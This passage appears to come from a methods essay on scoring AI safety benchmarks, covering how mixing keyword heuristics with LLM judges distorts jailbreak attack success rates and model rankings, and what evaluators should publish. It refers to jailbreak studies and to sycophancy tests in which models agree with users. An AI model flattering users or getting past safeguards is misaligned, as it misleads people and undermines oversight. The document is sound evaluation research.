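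Gringras (2026) also assigned graders by benchmark in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of six models and 60,112 responses. A program extracted the chosen option from 80.7% of the responses, and an LLM judge graded the other 19.3%. Even simple extraction can go wrong. In a related test, a faulty search pattern created a false gap of 48 points, which someone found only by reading the responses next to their scores.

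### Why the prompt should determine the grader

If the prompt category determines the grader, and every model gets the same prompts, the difference between two models' mixed rates is

sum over categories of (category's share of prompts) × (A's rate − B's rate, both from that category's grader)

Each term compares the two models using one grader and the same prompts. Both models always have the same coverage, and the content of a response can't affect which grader scores it.

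This doesn't make the graders accurate. The terse and verbose models from the third section are equally harmful, and the judge would give both a rate of 21%. The table compares three ways of grading them. In the first, the judge grades a random half of the prompts, the same half for both models. In the second, a team saves money by sending long responses (here, harmful responses and verbose refusals) to the heuristic and short ones (terse refusals) to the judge. The third is a strict cascade.

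| Grader depends on | Terse model | Verbose model | Judge's part alone, terse | Judge's part alone, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 24% | 48% | 21% | 21% |
| The response's length | 23% | 75% | 5% | No responses |
| The heuristic's label (cascade) | 16.6% | 19.0% | 61% | 25% |

Assigning graders by prompt leaves a false gap of 24 points, because the heuristic misreads verbose refusals. Assigning them by length more than doubles that gap. The last two columns show a more important difference. With assignment by prompt, a reader who distrusts the heuristic can ignore its half of the prompts and still compare the models correctly on the rest. That isn't possible with assignment by length, because the judge grades only terse refusals from one model and nothing from the other.

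The cascade gives the smallest gap here because the judge re-reads everything the heuristic flags. But the Failure-First traces showed that a cascade can badly distort a ranking unless someone checks a random sample of each model's refusals.

The team should choose a grader for each category before it sees any results. Otherwise, someone can switch a category to a stricter or more lenient grader because the category's rate looks wrong, and will probably do so more often for surprising results than for expected ones. Running both graders on pilot data, as in the Garak study, is a good way to choose, and the team can then keep that choice for the real test.

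The choice of grader affects the results even when it is made in advance. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations of the prompts and graders from five safety benchmarks, reusing the same responses for every grader. All five graders were LLMs with different instructions. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 points across graders and 9.9 points across prompts. With only 13 models, the evidence that graders matter more than prompts is only suggestive. The safest model and two of the least safe stayed at nearly the same rank, but the models in the middle shifted, and one finance model's rank spanned nine positions.

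One of the graders counted almost any answer as unsafe and flagged 97% of responses to its own benchmark's prompts. The other four flagged 12% to 45% on the same prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left that grader out of their rankings because it barely distinguished between models. If a grader like this scored a quarter of the prompts in a mixed rate, it would add about 24 points to every model's score. The ranking would hardly change, but the overall rate would be useless as a measure of harm.

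The choice of format can also reverse a ranking. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form, and graded the multiple-choice answers by extraction and the open answers with an LLM judge. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, GPT-5.2 did best in multiple-choice form, resisting the user's view in 57% of answers, compared with 42% for Claude Opus 4.6. In open form, Opus did best, with 75% compared with 60% for GPT-5.2. The task and the grader changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the reversal.

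Assignment by prompt would be safer still if graders made similar errors on every model, but there is little evidence that they do. Erez and colleagues report that their uncertainty intervals for each attack have the same width for all three models, and conclude that uncertainty depends mainly on the attack. But they calculate the width from an agreement rate for each attack. If that rate pools the three models, as their description suggests, the widths would match even if the errors differed greatly between models.

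### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, so comparing two rates means comparing the quantities they estimate. To define such a quantity, a researcher must specify what counts as success, which harmful goals are of interest, and the conditions the attacker works under, such as the number of attempts. For a meaningful comparison, they require that the two quantities be comparable (conceptual coherence) and that each rate measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity).

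Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a failure of coherence with a medical example, in which two-year survival on a new treatment is compared with three-year survival on an old one. No increase in sample size would make that comparison valid. They find the same mistake in a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method generated 392 responses per request and in effect counted a success if any of them was harmful, while the second generated one. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 independent responses will be harmful 98% of the time. When they sent plain requests with no jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with highly random sampling, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

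For mixed graders, the coherence condition requires "harmful" to mean the same thing in both rates. A mixed rate estimates a blend of non-refusal and harm. If the grader depends only on the prompt, every model's rate estimates the same blend, so the comparison is coherent, though few readers would want to know that quantity. If the judge grades 90% of one model's responses and 30% of another's, the blends differ, and comparing the rates is like comparing survival over different periods.

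If both graders are meant to measure the same quantity, harm, and the heuristic just does it badly, the comparison would fail the validity condition instead.

A grader can be equally accurate on two systems and still favour one of them, so good average accuracy is not enough for validity. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target system and each jailbreak method. When a rate combines keyword and LLM grades, the team has to do this for both graders, on the kinds of response each one graded, because validating only the LLM judge leaves the errors in the rest of the dataset unmeasured.

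Repeated attempts make the heuristic's errors much worse. Suppose a request counts as a success if a grader flags any of ten responses, and all ten are harmless. If errors are independent and the false positive rates are those of the running example, the heuristic would report a success 99% of the time and the judge 40% of the time. A team that mixes graders should therefore also state how many attempts it allowed per request.

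Some prompts can suit one grader better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found some, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, that a model could answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Of ten prompts on political activities, they found one that a model clearly couldn't answer without breaking the policy, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly harmless. Refusal-phrase rules count any helpful answer as harmful, so they are a poor way to save money in categories with many borderline or harmless prompts.

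### What to publish

Publishing the assignment rule can take very little space. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) lists the grader and judge model for each of 19 benchmarks in a table. GPT-4.1-mini judges all ten safety benchmarks, and rules grade five tests that have fixed answers. The table also shows that the safety benchmarks use two judging functions, which readers couldn't tell from the model name alone.

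The most informative option is to run both graders on every response and publish both results. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* does this for an experiment on defences, in which each defence is an example of a refused attack placed before the prompt. The researchers found the best example for one model and then used it on others. With keyword labels, taking the defence from the model with the most similar behaviour cut the attack success rate by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 for a model from the same provider. With LLM labels, the cuts were 22.1 and 21.2 points, so the advantage of choosing by behaviour shrank from 4.1 points to 0.9. The keyword results alone would have made the method look far more useful than the LLM labels suggest.

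An earlier version of Gringras's study used a keyword refusal classifier, and the current version compares that classifier's labels with the LLM judge's on all 11,622 judged responses. Cohen's kappa was only 0.35. Only one of five exploratory findings stayed roughly the same, a fall in unnecessary refusals that was 15.3 points with the keyword labels and 13.7 with the judge's. With the judge's labels, an apparent fall of 14.2 points in one measure for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6, and an estimated rate of information leakage dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%.

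Rule-based graders can also fail to return a verdict, and the report should state how those cases were scored. In the same study, one way of running Gemini 3 Pro as an agent lowered its multiple-choice safety score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they were left out.

A team that can't run both graders on everything can still publish enough information for readers to judge a mixed rate. The last column of the table below uses the two identical models from the third section, whose mixed rates were 24% and 42%.

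| What to report | Why readers need it | The two identical models |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment rule, with the judge's version and prompt | It shows whether the grader depended on the prompt, the model or the response | Random within each model, but with different shares |
| Coverage by model and category | Unequal coverage can create or reverse a ranking | 90% and 30% |
| Harm rate from each grader separately | A combined rate hides how much each grader contributed | Judge: 21% for both. Heuristic: 51% for both |
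| Disagreement on dual-graded responses, in each direction, by model | It shows which way the heuristic errs relative to the judge, and whether that differs by model | Harmful by heuristic only: 33%. By judge only: 3% |
| Judge refusals and other missing verdicts, by model | A judge may decline more often on harmful responses | None |
| Random audit of keyword-labelled responses, partly by people | It corrects the rate without assumptions about how responses got their graders | About 21% for both by the judge, 20% by people |
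| Worst-case bounds | They show what the verdicts alone can establish | 18.9% to 28.9%, and 6.3% to 76.3% |

A team can produce the whole table from one file with a row for each response. Each row should record the model, the prompt category, both labels where they exist, the label used in the results, the reason for any missing verdict, and the response's probability of being selected for the audit. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't repair a comparison afterwards without such records. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not enough.
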